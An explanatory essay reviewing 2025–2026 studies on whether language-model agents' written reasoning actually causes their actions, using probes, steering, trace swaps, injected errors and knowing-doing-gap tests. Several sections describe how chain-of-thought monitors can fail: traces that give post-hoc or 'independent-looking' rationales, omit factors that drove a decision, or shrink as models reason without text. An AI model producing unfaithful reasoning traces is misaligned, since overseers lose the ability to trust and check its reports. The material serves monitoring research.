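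Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* that if a model always picks its most likely next token, what it has read already determines everything it will write. Restarting it halfway through a trace will therefore reproduce the same ending, whether or not it had settled on an answer by then. They instead tracked the probability that a small Qwen model assigned to each possible answer. On simple arithmetic questions, its preference settled an average of 17 to 31 tokens before the answer appeared. Steering moved that preference but didn't reliably change what the model wrote.

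A probe could predict tool calls from information about the prompt, without detecting a decision. Some When2Call questions come with no tools, for example, and a probe that detects an empty tool list will classify those correctly. Training another classifier on the prompt text alone would show how much the activations add, but Esakkiraja and colleagues report no such comparison.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, did make this comparison, but for a different choice. Their assistant, Qwen3-8B, followed a group conversation and had to decide whether to speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning, a probe of the model's activations scored 0.664, and a classifier that saw only the text scored 0.631, so the activations added little to what could be predicted from the conversation. After the reasoning, the probe scored 0.976, but this is less impressive than it looks because the activations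 by then also reflect the reasons the model has just written. Reasoning did change the behaviour, however. Of the moments when the model should have stayed silent, it interrupted at 99% without reasoning and 23% with it.

Both results may well be right, since it is often clear from the prompt whether any available tool can play a song, but harder to judge when to interrupt a conversation.

Steering is meant to test causation, but Esakkiraja and colleagues used a blunt version of it. They calculated the steering vector from activations before the reasoning, then applied it while the model read the prompt and at every token it wrote, so it was still acting while the model generated both its reasoning and its action. At the strongest setting for Qwen3-4B, the vector was 12 times the average difference between the two kinds of case. The experiment shows that the direction can influence tool calls,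 but not that the model's own, much smaller leaning at the start normally decides them.

One result suggests that the push worked partly through the reasoning. With reasoning switched off, the strongest push induced a tool call in 29% of Qwen3-4B's When2Call cases, compared with 62% when the model reasoned first. This gap would have no obvious explanation if the trace played no part in the decision. The push may have changed the reasoning, which then led the model to a different action, but a longer response also gave the push more tokens to act on. Experiments that swap one trace for another separate these possibilities better.

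Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, report a case in which success at predicting models' answers did not match success at influencing them. They first studied five small models that were not specially trained to reason. Probes predicted the answers almost perfectly when the task was to spot anachronisms, such as a soldier with an iPhone at Iwo Jima, and reasoning did little to improve most models' accuracy on that task. The probes' predictions were much weaker on logic puzzles, where reasoning helped most. Steering flipped many answers, though Cox and colleagues acknowledge that it may have acted partly on the words of the final answer.

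Cox and colleagues then repeated the experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model. The probe still predicted the model's answers about anachronisms well, with a score above 0.9, but steering flipped barely more answers than a push in an irrelevant direction. The method therefore found an early signal but could not show that the model relied on it. They suspect that reinforcement learning had made the answer depend more on the written reasoning.

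### Easy choices and long tasks

When a choice between two options depends mostly on facts in the prompt, small models often lean strongly toward one option before they write anything. They can also write fluent reasons for a choice that someone else imposed on them. An agent's explanation for a tool call is therefore weak evidence of why it made the call.

However, an early leaning is not evidence against optimisation. An agent might settle on 20 cans before it writes anything because it has already taken account of the low chance of high demand, as an experienced shopkeeper might. The can-ordering test could show whether the early reading changes with the odds. Esakkiraja and colleagues manipulated the decision but did not vary the consequences of a tool call, so their results mainly concern whether reasoning traces are faithful.

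The early leaning isn't always final. In up to a fifth of cases, the first decoded decision differed from the last. Some of these differences may be probe errors, and in others the reasoning may have changed the outcome. Jo's experiment contains a possible example of reasoning changing the outcome. Qwen3-8B had to say whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, and in 194 of 210 runs it recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. Nine of the ten correct answers came after written reasoning. Jo examined the activations in six of the correct runs, and in five of them the model still seemed to favour walking just before it recommended driving. Six runs is a very small sample, but the results fit the idea that reasoning occasionally overrides a bad first guess.

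Occasional changes matter more in a long task. If an agent makes ten decisions, and each has an independent 80% chance of matching its early reading, all ten will match in only about 11% of runs. If each decision also changes the next problem, as it does in a shop, someone who knew only the early readings would soon be unable to predict the agent's actions.

Models also seem to depend more on their written reasoning when tasks are harder. Jia and Mu changed one step in a correct solution, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. With Gemma 2 9B, a changed number was about 16 times as likely to lead to a wrong answer in a difficult arithmetic task as in school-level word problems. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), agents in a grid world typically settled on a move about halfway through their reasoning. But how hard a task is depends on the model. Boppana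 and colleagues found that the largest DeepSeek-R1 model settled on its MMLU answers earlier than smaller models in the same family. The strongest models of late 2026 may find many business decisions as easy as DeepSeek-R1 found those questions. If so, their reasoning traces could be performative on much harder work than anyone has tested in this way.

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence from longer tasks. The researchers switched off written reasoning in Qwen3-8B and found that changing one verb in a request could change whether the model used a tool. It called a tool when asked to "write" a function but replied in words when asked to "discuss" the same function. They calculated a steering vector from such pairs and applied it at single decision points in customer-service tasks with 16 to 43 tools and thousands of words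 of history. Adding the vector produced a tool call in 70% of the cases where the model would have replied in words, and subtracting it prevented 37% of the calls the model would have made. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. A compact internal signal can therefore influence tool calls in the middle of a long task without any written reasoning.

That signal concerns whether to call a tool, though, and a shop's agent also has to decide what to sell and whom to trust. A probe needs a list of possible answers to choose from, and open-ended work doesn't supply one. An action settled before any new reasoning is written can also result from reasoning the agent wrote earlier. In an agent like Codex, the scaffold keeps earlier reasoning in the prompt, so by the fiftieth step, the activations that a probe reads before any new reasoning already depend on what the model wrote in the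 previous 49 steps. The agent might settle on 20 cans before it writes anything that morning because of a calculation it wrote out the week before.

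## When does the written reasoning change the action?

An experimenter can test whether an agent's action depends on its written reasoning by changing the reasoning, keeping the rest of the prompt the same, and seeing whether the action changes. Suppose the shop's agent orders 20 cans in a week when high demand has a 20% chance. The experimenter keeps that week's prompt but replaces the reasoning with what the agent wrote in a week when high demand had a 50% chance. If the agent now orders 60, its order depends on the written reasoning. If it still orders 20, it is taking the odds from the prompt, and the written reasoning makes no difference.

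Deleting the trace is a cruder test, because it also removes the extra computation the model performs while writing. Researchers can control for this by substituting meaningless filler of the same length. They can also insert a mistake into one step and leave most of the trace unchanged.

### Files that may be locked

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) applies swaps, deletions and filler to an agent that must track a changing situation. The agent manages three log files and a report. It must move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. The first message lists which files are locked. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background program toggles the lock on a random file and announces the file's name, but not whether it is now locked. The prompt always contains the full history, so the agent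 can work out the state of every lock, but only by combining events from several turns.

The agents ran on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which can either reason before each command or answer directly. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule about locks. With reasoning, 1.9% did, even though the researchers deleted each turn's reasoning before the next turn. For Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning lowered the rate from 15.2% to 4.8%.

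To test whether the content of the reasoning mattered, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved prompts for each model and changed only the text between the prompt and the command. Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 49% of its attempts with no reasoning and in 6% after its own reasoning. A row of dots as long as the reasoning left the rate at 47%. Fluent, on-topic reasoning from a different episode, which described other events, raised it to 82%. An accurate table of every lock lowered it only to 32%, so the model's own reasoning must have done more than recover the facts.

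The main experiment used pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start. The model wrote reasoning for each history, and the researchers then swapped the reasoning between the two. In half of the experiment, the file's lock never changed. In the other half, it switched once before the decision, so the opening list was out of date. The model always chose its most likely next token, so random sampling can't explain any difference.

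The table shows how often the agent moved the file. The first number in each cell is for the version where the file was locked when the agent decided, so moving it broke the rule. The second is for the version where the file was unlocked and moving it was useful.

| Model | Lock | Pairs | No reasoning | Own reasoning | Other version's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Never changed | 114 | 4 / 18 | 0 / 45 | 43 / at most 2 |
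| Qwen3.5-9B | Never changed | 104 | 9 / 31 | 0 / 41 | 41 / at most 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Switched once | 122 | 17 / 4 | 4 / 37 | 39 / 4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Switched once | 303 | 98 / 13 | 7 / 12 | 12 / 7 |

When the lock never changed, neither model moved a locked file after its own reasoning. When given the reasoning for the unlocked version instead, both models moved the file about as often as when it was unlocked, even though the prompt still listed it as locked.

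When the lock switched midway, Qwen3-8B without reasoning tended to follow the outdated list. Its own reasoning corrected this mistake, and the swapped reasoning brought it back. In Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning stopped nearly all moves of locked files but didn't lead the model to move more unlocked ones, and the swap changed little. In a related test, this model often checked a file's lock instead of acting, which may be why there were so few moves for the swap to change.

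A complete trace usually ends with a plan, such as moving a particular file, so in these swaps the agent may simply carry out the last line. When the researchers edited only the statements about the lock, the move changed in just one pair. The swaps therefore show that the written plan controls the command, but the model might have settled on that plan internally before writing the earlier sentences. The comparison with no reasoning makes this less likely to be the full explanation. Qwen3-8B moved the unlocked file in 45 pairs after reasoning and in only 18 without it, so in many cases writing must have changed what it did.

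### Old notes and new reasoning

Mouseli and Moayedi also tested the effect of leaving an outdated conclusion from an earlier turn in the prompt. In 75 cases, the agent's notes in an earlier reply correctly described a file as unlocked, and a new announcement then meant that it was locked. When Qwen3-8B acted without fresh reasoning, the old notes made it worse at responding to the change. It moved the locked file in 31 cases when it could see the notes and in 10 when the researchers had deleted them.

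Fresh reasoning helped, but Qwen3-8B still moved the file in 21 of the 75 cases. In all 21, the file's lock had already switched at least once, and the model seems to have confused the announcements. When the researchers numbered the announcements, its mistakes fell by half.

Old reasoning can still help, though. In episodes twice as long, with seven lock changes instead of three, keeping all earlier reasoning cut Qwen3-8B's rule-breaking from 4.6% to 1.7% of attempts, even though the model also reasoned afresh at each turn. *When Should Agents Think?* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2026) examines how long a passage of reasoning stays useful. The researchers took successful runs by Qwen3.5-9B in a simulated science laboratory and an online shop, removed all the reasoning after a chosen turn, and checked whether the model would still pick the same actions. Some passages supported only the next action,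 while others supported several turns. They then trained the model to reason only when its earlier reasoning was no longer enough. Compared with ordinary training, this cut the reasoning text by 80% in the shopping task and 32% in the science task, without reducing performance.

If the shop's agent places the same order after an experimenter deletes that day's reasoning, the order may still depend on written reasoning.

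### Putting a mistake into the reasoning

Jia and Mu's error-injection experiments avoid the problem with the last line of a trace because the model has to continue from the altered step and write its own conclusion. In arithmetic, they changed a number or an operation. In other subjects, they added text that, for example, confidently asserted a wrong answer or ruled out the right one. The model could then reach the right answer anyway, notice and correct the mistake, or follow it to a wrong answer.

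Gemma 2 9B followed the mistake in 3.9% of cases on school-level word problems, 22.3% on MMLU's multiple-choice questions and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The last figure is probably too high. Two people who checked a random sample of the labels put it at 24%, though the order of the three tests stayed the same. The best evidence comes from within MMLU, where the format and the types of mistake were identical across subjects. The model followed 7.5% of mistakes in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts.

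The size of the mistake hardly mattered. Adding one to a number did nearly as much damage as doubling it and adding three. The rate reached 64.5% when numbers in long arithmetic expressions were changed. Mistakes near the start of a solution did more harm than those near the end.

The rate also varied between models. Llama 3.1 8B, which got fewer of the original questions right, followed 62.8% of the mistakes on MMLU, while a small DeepSeek model trained specifically to reason followed only 2.7%. The DeepSeek model's written reasoning may still have affected its answers. A model can recover by ignoring the changed step or by rereading it and fixing it in writing, and in the second case the text contributes substantially to the answer. Jia and Mu could not reliably separate these two kinds of recovery, since the split changed drastically with the instructions they gave the AI judge. Those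 instructions did not drastically change the count of mistakes that led to wrong answers.

The researchers also used a probe to examine the model's internals. It correctly identified which of the three outcomes a case belonged to 75% of the time, about eight percentage points better than always guessing the most common one. A similar probe had scored 99.9% with an earlier, cruder set of labels, largely because those labels reflected the type of mistake the researchers had inserted. Steering the model along a single direction never changed the outcome. Steering it along eight directions at once corrected 14 of 57 cases in which the model had followed a mistake. The internal measurements therefore partly predicted when the written reasoning would affect the action, but gave the researchers almost no control over whether it did.

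### What fits between two words

Small models often lean towards a tool call before they write anything, yet similar models move the wrong file when someone swaps their reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) draws a distinction that largely reconciles these seemingly conflicting findings. A model may write out its reasoning because it can't do the task otherwise, or only because it tends to. In the first case, the text must contain something that the model uses.

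Their argument rests on a limit that also came up in the dispute over Byrnes's textbook: a model can return a result to its first layer only by writing it down. A calculation with too many consecutive steps for one pass must therefore go through the text.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure this in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break a network's work into simple operations on at most two numbers and count the longest chain between one readable token and the next. Operations that can run in parallel count as one step. A network can add four numbers by adding two pairs at the same time and then adding the two results, for a depth of 2. Adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* rounds, rounded up.

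By this count, Gemma 3 1B has a depth of at most 4,490 and Gemma 3 27B at most 11,662. The larger model has about 27 times as many parameters but only 2.6 times the maximum depth, so making a model bigger adds much more capacity for knowledge and parallel work than for consecutive steps. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure and finds that depth in open models mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years.

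A small model can largely work out whether an available tool can play a song while it reads the prompt. In a long arithmetic expression, each step needs an earlier result, and changing a number did the most damage there. The findings can therefore be reconciled by whether the model can do the computation behind an action without writing it out. If it can't, the action has to depend on what it writes.

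But depth sets only an upper limit on what a model can work out without written reasoning, and the model's skill also matters. A network with dozens of layers should have room to track three lock changes, but Qwen3-8B apparently never learned to do it reliably. When Mouseli and Moayedi ran their task on Qwen3 models of several sizes, reasoning reduced rule-breaking by 20.5 percentage points at 8 billion parameters and by 11.5 at 14 billion, because the larger model broke the rules less often without it.

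Written reasoning must affect the action when the task can't be done without it, but it can also matter when there is nothing to calculate. Of the 112 times that Qwen3-8B without reasoning broke the rule on a log file, 106 involved a file that the prompt had plainly described as locked and whose lock status had not changed since.

### A trace can drive the action and leave out a cause

In 2025, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argued that a trace's usefulness to a monitor also depends on whether the model needs the trace to do the task. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) report in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that Emmons and colleagues traced the known cases of misleading traces to tasks that models could do without one, where the trace could justify an answer the model already had. On tasks that required a trace, Emmons and colleagues found that a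 monitor reading it could detect what they were looking for almost every time.

Bürger and colleagues then found an exception. They gave Qwen3-8B patient records with 22 pieces of information and asked it to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They counted a trace as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without one. For each record, they deleted one item, such as the patient's sex, and compared about a thousand traces written with the item and a thousand without it.

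If the model is right 50% of the time with the item and 40% without it, the item must have contributed to at least 10 of every 50 correct answers, or 20%. By this method, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and the "query on thyroxine" entry at least 24%. The model almost never mentioned either as a reason in its traces.

The patient's sex affected the diagnosis mainly by changing the reasoning trace, which the model needed to reach the diagnosis, even though the trace didn't mention sex. To test whether the model was instead adjusting its answer at the last moment, the researchers took traces written without the patient's sex and found the earliest point at which the model had settled on an answer. At that point they added the sex to the record and left the trace unchanged. This produced only about 7% of the full effect.

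A trace can thus cause an action and still be incomplete. In the shop, suppose the prompt includes last month's sales, a weather forecast and a supplier's newsletter about record drink sales in another country. The agent's trace discusses the sales and the weather, estimates a 50% chance of high demand, works out the expected profits correctly and settles on 60 cans. Without the newsletter, the agent reads the same sales and weather more soberly, estimates 20% and settles on 20 cans. Neither trace mentions the newsletter. An experimenter who tries every combination gets these orders:

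| Prompt | Trace with the 50% estimate | Trace with the 20% estimate |
|---|---|---|
| With the newsletter | 60 cans | 20 cans |
| Without the newsletter | 60 cans | 20 cans |

Swapping the trace always changes the order, while adding or removing the newsletter never does if the trace stays fixed. The trace therefore causes the order and would get the highest score on a swap test. Yet the newsletter changed the order by changing the estimate, and an owner who checked every line of the arithmetic would find nothing wrong. To discover the newsletter's influence, the owner would have to remove it and have the agent write many new traces, as Bürger and colleagues did with the patients' records.

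Many omissions are harmless. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The trace is incomplete, but a reader who knows the fact can still follow it. No reader could fill in the newsletter from what they already know.

Bürger and colleagues suspect that a trace will reliably reveal a factor if the model needs many consecutive passes devoted mainly to that factor. A newsletter can make an estimate slightly more optimistic without any such passes, whereas a supplier's complicated discount schedule would probably show up in the text because the agent would have to work through it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites supporting evidence that monitors do better when a factor shapes the intermediate reasoning than when it acts mainly on the final answer.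 The thyroid study suggests that shaping the reasoning slightly may not be enough to reveal the factor.

### Frontier models need less text

The experiments on swaps and injected errors used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the largest that Bürger and colleagues tested had 31 billion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a much stronger model can now do many more tasks without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra this way on competition mathematics. Astra's time horizon, roughly how long a person would need for the problems that the model solves half the time, was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute notes that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the figure.

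A jump of that size is surprising if depth is growing slowly. Astra may make better use of a similar number of layers, or its architecture may differ. The news site Forkast reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, a design that sends activations through the same layers repeatedly before producing the next token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that recurrence would let a model reason at length without writing any text. However, one short news report is weak evidence that Astra uses this design.

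Astra's traces also reveal less. OpenAI had a second model read them and answer questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. The second model did worse with Astra's traces than with GPT-5.6 Sol's, mostly because Astra wrote shorter traces and sometimes none. The gap largely closed for longer traces.

It stayed open on two tests. One used health questions to which the researchers had added the patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers overall, but the trace gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". This resembles the newsletter case, except that here the model may not have needed the trace. Oddly, Astra's final replies acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than its predecessor's had, so on this test the reply had become a better guide than before, even though the trace had become a worse one.

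These tests measure what a reader can infer, but they don't show how far Astra's actions would follow a swapped trace. Calculating the expected profits from three possible orders of cans is far easier than half an hour of competition mathematics, so Astra could probably choose the order without writing anything, and its stated reasons might then have no effect. To run the shop for a season, however, Astra has to combine prices, deliveries and complaints from hundreds of turns, and each decision depends on the results of earlier ones. It will have to do some of that work in traces and notes, which an experimenter can change to see how its actions respond.

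## Do agents act on what they know?

An agent can reach the right answer in its written reasoning and then fail to act on it. The shop's agent might work out that 20 cans is the best order and then order 60. Researchers call this failure the knowing-doing gap, whether the model can state the knowledge or a probe can find it in the model's activations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common form, in which a model writes a correct program for a problem but doesn't follow the program's steps when it has to solve the problem itself. Running the program in an interpreter avoids this failure, so the model did have a working method.

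The gap is compatible with the file-moving experiments, in which small models mostly carried out the plan their reasoning ended with. A trace can include a correct calculation and still end with a plan that doesn't follow from it.

### Buttons the model never pressed

Earlier researchers had noticed the gap in games, but Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) were the first to measure it in detail, in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. They used a multi-armed bandit, a standard test of how an agent balances trying new options against using the good ones it has found. The model chooses from a row of coloured buttons, each of which gives a random reward around its own hidden average. It has 50 presses to earn as much as it can, and the prompt lists its earlier presses and their rewards.

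The researchers tested three Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. All three were greedy, meaning they settled early on the best button found so far. With ten buttons, the smallest model tried four on average and the larger two tried 6.5, and they rarely tried a new one after the tenth press. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about a quarter of the buttons.

The smallest model also usually copied the button that appeared many times in its prompt's history, even if that button gave low rewards. It picked the most frequent button 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the largest model. Schmied and colleagues suspect that pretraining causes this copying, which would fit the view that small models continue whatever pattern is in the prompt.

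To measure the knowing-doing gap, they told the largest model to use the upper confidence bound method (UCB), which scores each button and presses the one with the highest score. In its standard form, the score is the button's average reward plus √(2 ln *t* / *n*), where *t* is the total number of presses so far and *n* is the number for that button. Suppose red has averaged 0.6 over eight presses and blue 0.5 over two. Red scores 1.36 and blue scores 2.02, so the method presses blue because blue has been pressed less often. The method presses any untried button first.

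The model had to write out the method, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button in 87% of its rationales. In those cases, it pressed the right button only about 24% of the time, and 64% of the time it made a greedy choice, pressing the best-scoring button it had already tried. Under the researchers' definitions, a press could count as greedy only if the right button was still untried, so the model had usually worked out that it should try something new but pressed a familiar button instead.

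The model failed to follow its instructions and its own calculation, but this wasn't always a bad choice. Exploring 20 buttons uses up many of the 50 available presses, and the two larger models lost less reward than UCB did in that version of the task. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen et al. (2026) found that agents trained to imitate UCB learned to beat it by exploiting known options more.

### What training on rewards changed

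Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models by reinforcement learning on the rewards from the buttons. Both models lost less reward afterwards. The smallest model's coverage of the ten buttons rose by 12%, after falling early in training. It also copied the most frequent button in its history less often. That button's share of presses fell from 70% to 35% when the history contained at most ten repetitions, but stayed high after many repetitions.

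The trained models still explored less well than UCB. A bonus of one point for each untried button during training raised the smallest model's coverage from about 50% to 70%. Making a model press every button once at the start helped a lot, and brought the largest model close to UCB without training. That model could choose well among buttons it had information about, but didn't gather the information on its own.

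Imitation also worked when the examples were good enough. After training on 32,000 games played by UCB, the smallest model did about as well as UCB. So learning by imitation doesn't have to produce poor exploration. Models may explore poorly because ordinary text seldom shows anyone exploring systematically.

Schmied and colleagues conclude that reward training narrows the knowing-doing gap. Their evidence is stronger for an effect on exploration, because they compared rationales with button presses only in the largest model, which they didn't train.

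### Newer models

Gemma 2 dates from 2024. In a 2026 version of the paper, Schmied and colleagues report the same biases in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which are about as old. *PaperGuide* (2026) gave a similar test to a small Qwen2.5 model, whose main problem was failing to identify the right option. It did so in only 13.7% of steps, and when it did, it chose that option 41.6% of the time. In *Semantic Bandits* (2026), models with 8 billion parameters still explored too little, while Qwen3-14B did about as well as a model twice its size.

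Reasoning before acting seems to close much of the gap between what a model knows and what it does on single decisions. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) looked at tasks that always require an external tool. The ordinary version of Qwen3-235B often recognised that it needed the tool but failed to call it. This was 42.58 percentage points more common than the reverse, where the model judged that it didn't need the tool but called it anyway. In the version that reasons first, the difference was 1.96 points.

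A small gap between what a model's reasoning identifies and what it decides isn't always a good sign. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested several models on cancer cases. In 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision left it out. The most cautious models had the largest gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest because it committed to an action more readily, and often to the wrong one.

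### Noticing a problem and paying too much to solve it

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail to use what it knows. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) put four models from roughly the first half of 2026 in charge of ordering for a simulated electronics importer for 26 weeks. Six hidden conditions, such as port congestion, a failing supplier or a shift in demand, change at random and produce noisy signals. Each week the agent writes down what it thinks is happening and places an order. Sea freight costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, air freight costs $15 a unit and arrives the next week, and every missed sale costs $20.

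Deb and Krishnan scored the agents on a scale set by two programs. A rule that ignores the signs and tops up stock to a fixed level scores 0. A program that receives the same signs as the agent, calculates the probability of each hidden condition and picks the cheapest option across about 200 simulated futures scores 1.

| Model | Hidden problems noticed | Average score | Runs cheaper than the simple rule |
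|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

All four agents usually noticed a problem within a week, so that can't explain the difference in cost. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 recognised that the port was congested but stopped ordering by sea because 104 units were already on their way. Those units were stuck behind the same congestion, and the run ended with four weeks of empty shelves. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the opposite mistake after it spotted a canal closure. It locked in its freight rates for four weeks, flew in extra units and ordered 80 more, although 117 were in transit and customers bought only about 20 a week. The canal reopened after two weeks, but the agent still had to pay for these decisions.

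Deb and Krishnan also counted how often the shelves were empty in weeks when an agent had correctly named a problem. The rate was 24% to 34%, but it is a poor measure of the gap between what agents know and what they do. Every model had fewer empty shelves in weeks when it missed a problem, because the problems agents notice tend to be the severe ones.

Deb and Krishnan conclude that the agents fail mainly at acting, rather than at working out what is happening. The evidence supports a narrower claim, because an agent that names a canal closure may still be unable to predict how long it will last, whereas the reference program had the true probabilities. DeepSeek-V4-Pro might therefore have acted sensibly on a bad forecast.

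### Beliefs and values in a grid world

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* goes further and estimates both what an agent believes and what it wants. The agent, running on OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, has to fetch a key, open a locked door and reach a goal on a 9 × 9 grid, moving one cell at a time. Its prompt shows the whole grid and whether the agent has the key. The researchers analysed 3,194 moves. For comparison, they also made the model choose each move without reasoning first.

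The researchers used probes on the model's activations to measure the agent's beliefs, as probabilities for where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They estimated its values with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the preferences that would explain a set of choices. They assumed that the agent chooses each move with probability proportional to an exponential of the value of the state it leads to, and adjusted the values to make the agent's actual moves as likely as possible.

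With both estimates, they could calculate how much value a move was expected to lose and split that loss into two parts. Let V(*a*, *s*) be the value of taking action *a* in state *s*. Let E be the average over the states the agent might be in, weighted by its beliefs, and let each maximum run over the available actions *a′*.

- The belief-action gap is R = max E[V(*a′*, *s*)] − E[V(*a*, *s*)]. This is the value lost by not taking the best action given the agent's beliefs.
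- The value of perfect information is I = E[max V(*a′*, *s*)] − max E[V(*a′*, *s*)]. This is what the agent would gain by learning the true state before it chose.
- The expected regret is E[max V(*a′*, *s*)] − E[V(*a*, *s*)], which equals R + I.

The shop example has two states, low and high demand, and two actions, ordering 20 cans or ordering 60. Ordering 20 earns $40 in either state, while ordering 60 earns nothing if demand is low and $120 if it is high.

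| Believed chance of high demand | Order | Expected profit | Best order's expected profit | Expected profit with perfect information | R | I | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 cans | $24 | $40 | $56 | $16 | $16 | $32 |
| 20% | 20 cans | $40 | $40 | $56 | $0 | $16 | $16 |
| 50% | 60 cans | $60 | $60 | $80 | $0 | $20 | $20 |
| 50% | 20 cans | $40 | $60 | $80 | $20 | $20 | $40 |

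An agent that believes in a 20% chance and orders 60 cans has a gap of $16. It can close the gap by ordering 20 cans instead, or by coming to believe that the chance is 50%, which would make 60 the best order. A smaller gap therefore shows that belief and action fit together better, but not whether the belief or the action changed.

In the grid world, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, but the value of perfect information rose from 0.214 to 0.314. Total expected regret, the sum of the two, therefore fell only from 0.681 to 0.582. In states outside their training data, the probes placed the agent within one cell of its true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning but only 60.8% after. Reasoning apparently made the moves more consistent with the estimated beliefs without making those beliefs more precise.

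The weak point is the value model, which predicted only 29.2% of held-out moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, when random guessing among four directions would get 25%. If the estimated values barely predict what an agent does, a loss measured in those values may not be a loss by the agent's own standards. The comparison is also somewhat circular. The researchers inferred separate values from the moves made without reasoning and the moves made with it, and the values fitted the moves made with reasoning better. A better fit alone makes moves look more consistent, so part of the fall from 0.467 to 0.268 may come from the method.

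Other results in the study don't depend on the value model. In 95 runs, the researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move. The probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace to 0.92 in the last quarter. The model's preferred move changed six times on average and typically settled about halfway through, roughly 500 tokens before the model stated a decision.

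The model rarely corrected a factual mistake when it changed its preferred move. The researchers asked it six questions about its surroundings as it reasoned. Across 682 changes of preferred move, at least one answer switched between right and wrong in only 14 cases. In 66 of the 161 cases where the model abandoned a best move for a worse one, all six answers stayed correct. In three examples, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. These examples are more direct evidence of a knowing-doing gap than the fall in R, but they can't show how common such moves are because there are only three.

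The researchers also took the prompt from one decision and added part of the reasoning trace from another that had ended in a different move. The model gave the move from the added trace a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the prompt's original move only 0.13 to 0.17. Even adding one sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct changed its preferred move in 62.5% of cases where it had been at least 95% sure. By contrast, steering the model's activations near the end of the trace produced the intended move only 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random change to them did.

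As in the other experiments that swap traces, the text clearly influenced the action strongly. But the transplant doesn't show that the model acted against its beliefs, because a trace written for another part of the grid may have changed its belief about where it was.

### Do stated probabilities explain the choices?

Inferred values are unreliable, so it would help to test an agent without needing to know its preferences. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, proposes such a test for medical diagnosis. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, apparently a version of the same study, gives the details. The researchers asked a model how likely a patient was to have a condition. In a separate conversation, they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. They then checked whether any roughly rational decision maker, whatever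 its preferences, could hold the stated beliefs and make those choices.

Such a decision maker's stated probability must reflect everything it knows about the patient's condition. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease and diagnoses it in 50 of them. If 20 of those 50 have the disease, compared with 10 of the other 50, the diagnoses drew on information that the stated 30% left out. The decision maker's choices must also shift consistently towards a diagnosis as the stated probability rises.

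The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with both little and extensive reasoning on four medical problems. In all 16 combinations, the model's choices contained information that its stated probability left out, though usually not much. Adding the choice to the stated probability improved predictions of the patient's true condition by about 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The choices clearly moved in the right direction in nine combinations and clearly broke the rule in one, Llama 4 Scout's decisions about children with fever.

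This is almost the reverse of the knowing-doing gap, since the models acted on knowledge that their stated probabilities did not reflect. Anyone who measures a model's knowledge only by what it says may therefore underestimate that knowledge and misjudge how well the model uses it.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, applied a related method to newer models, up to GPT-5.6 Terra. They asked 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. They then predicted each model's answers from a single number per case, representing the model's degree of belief. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable.

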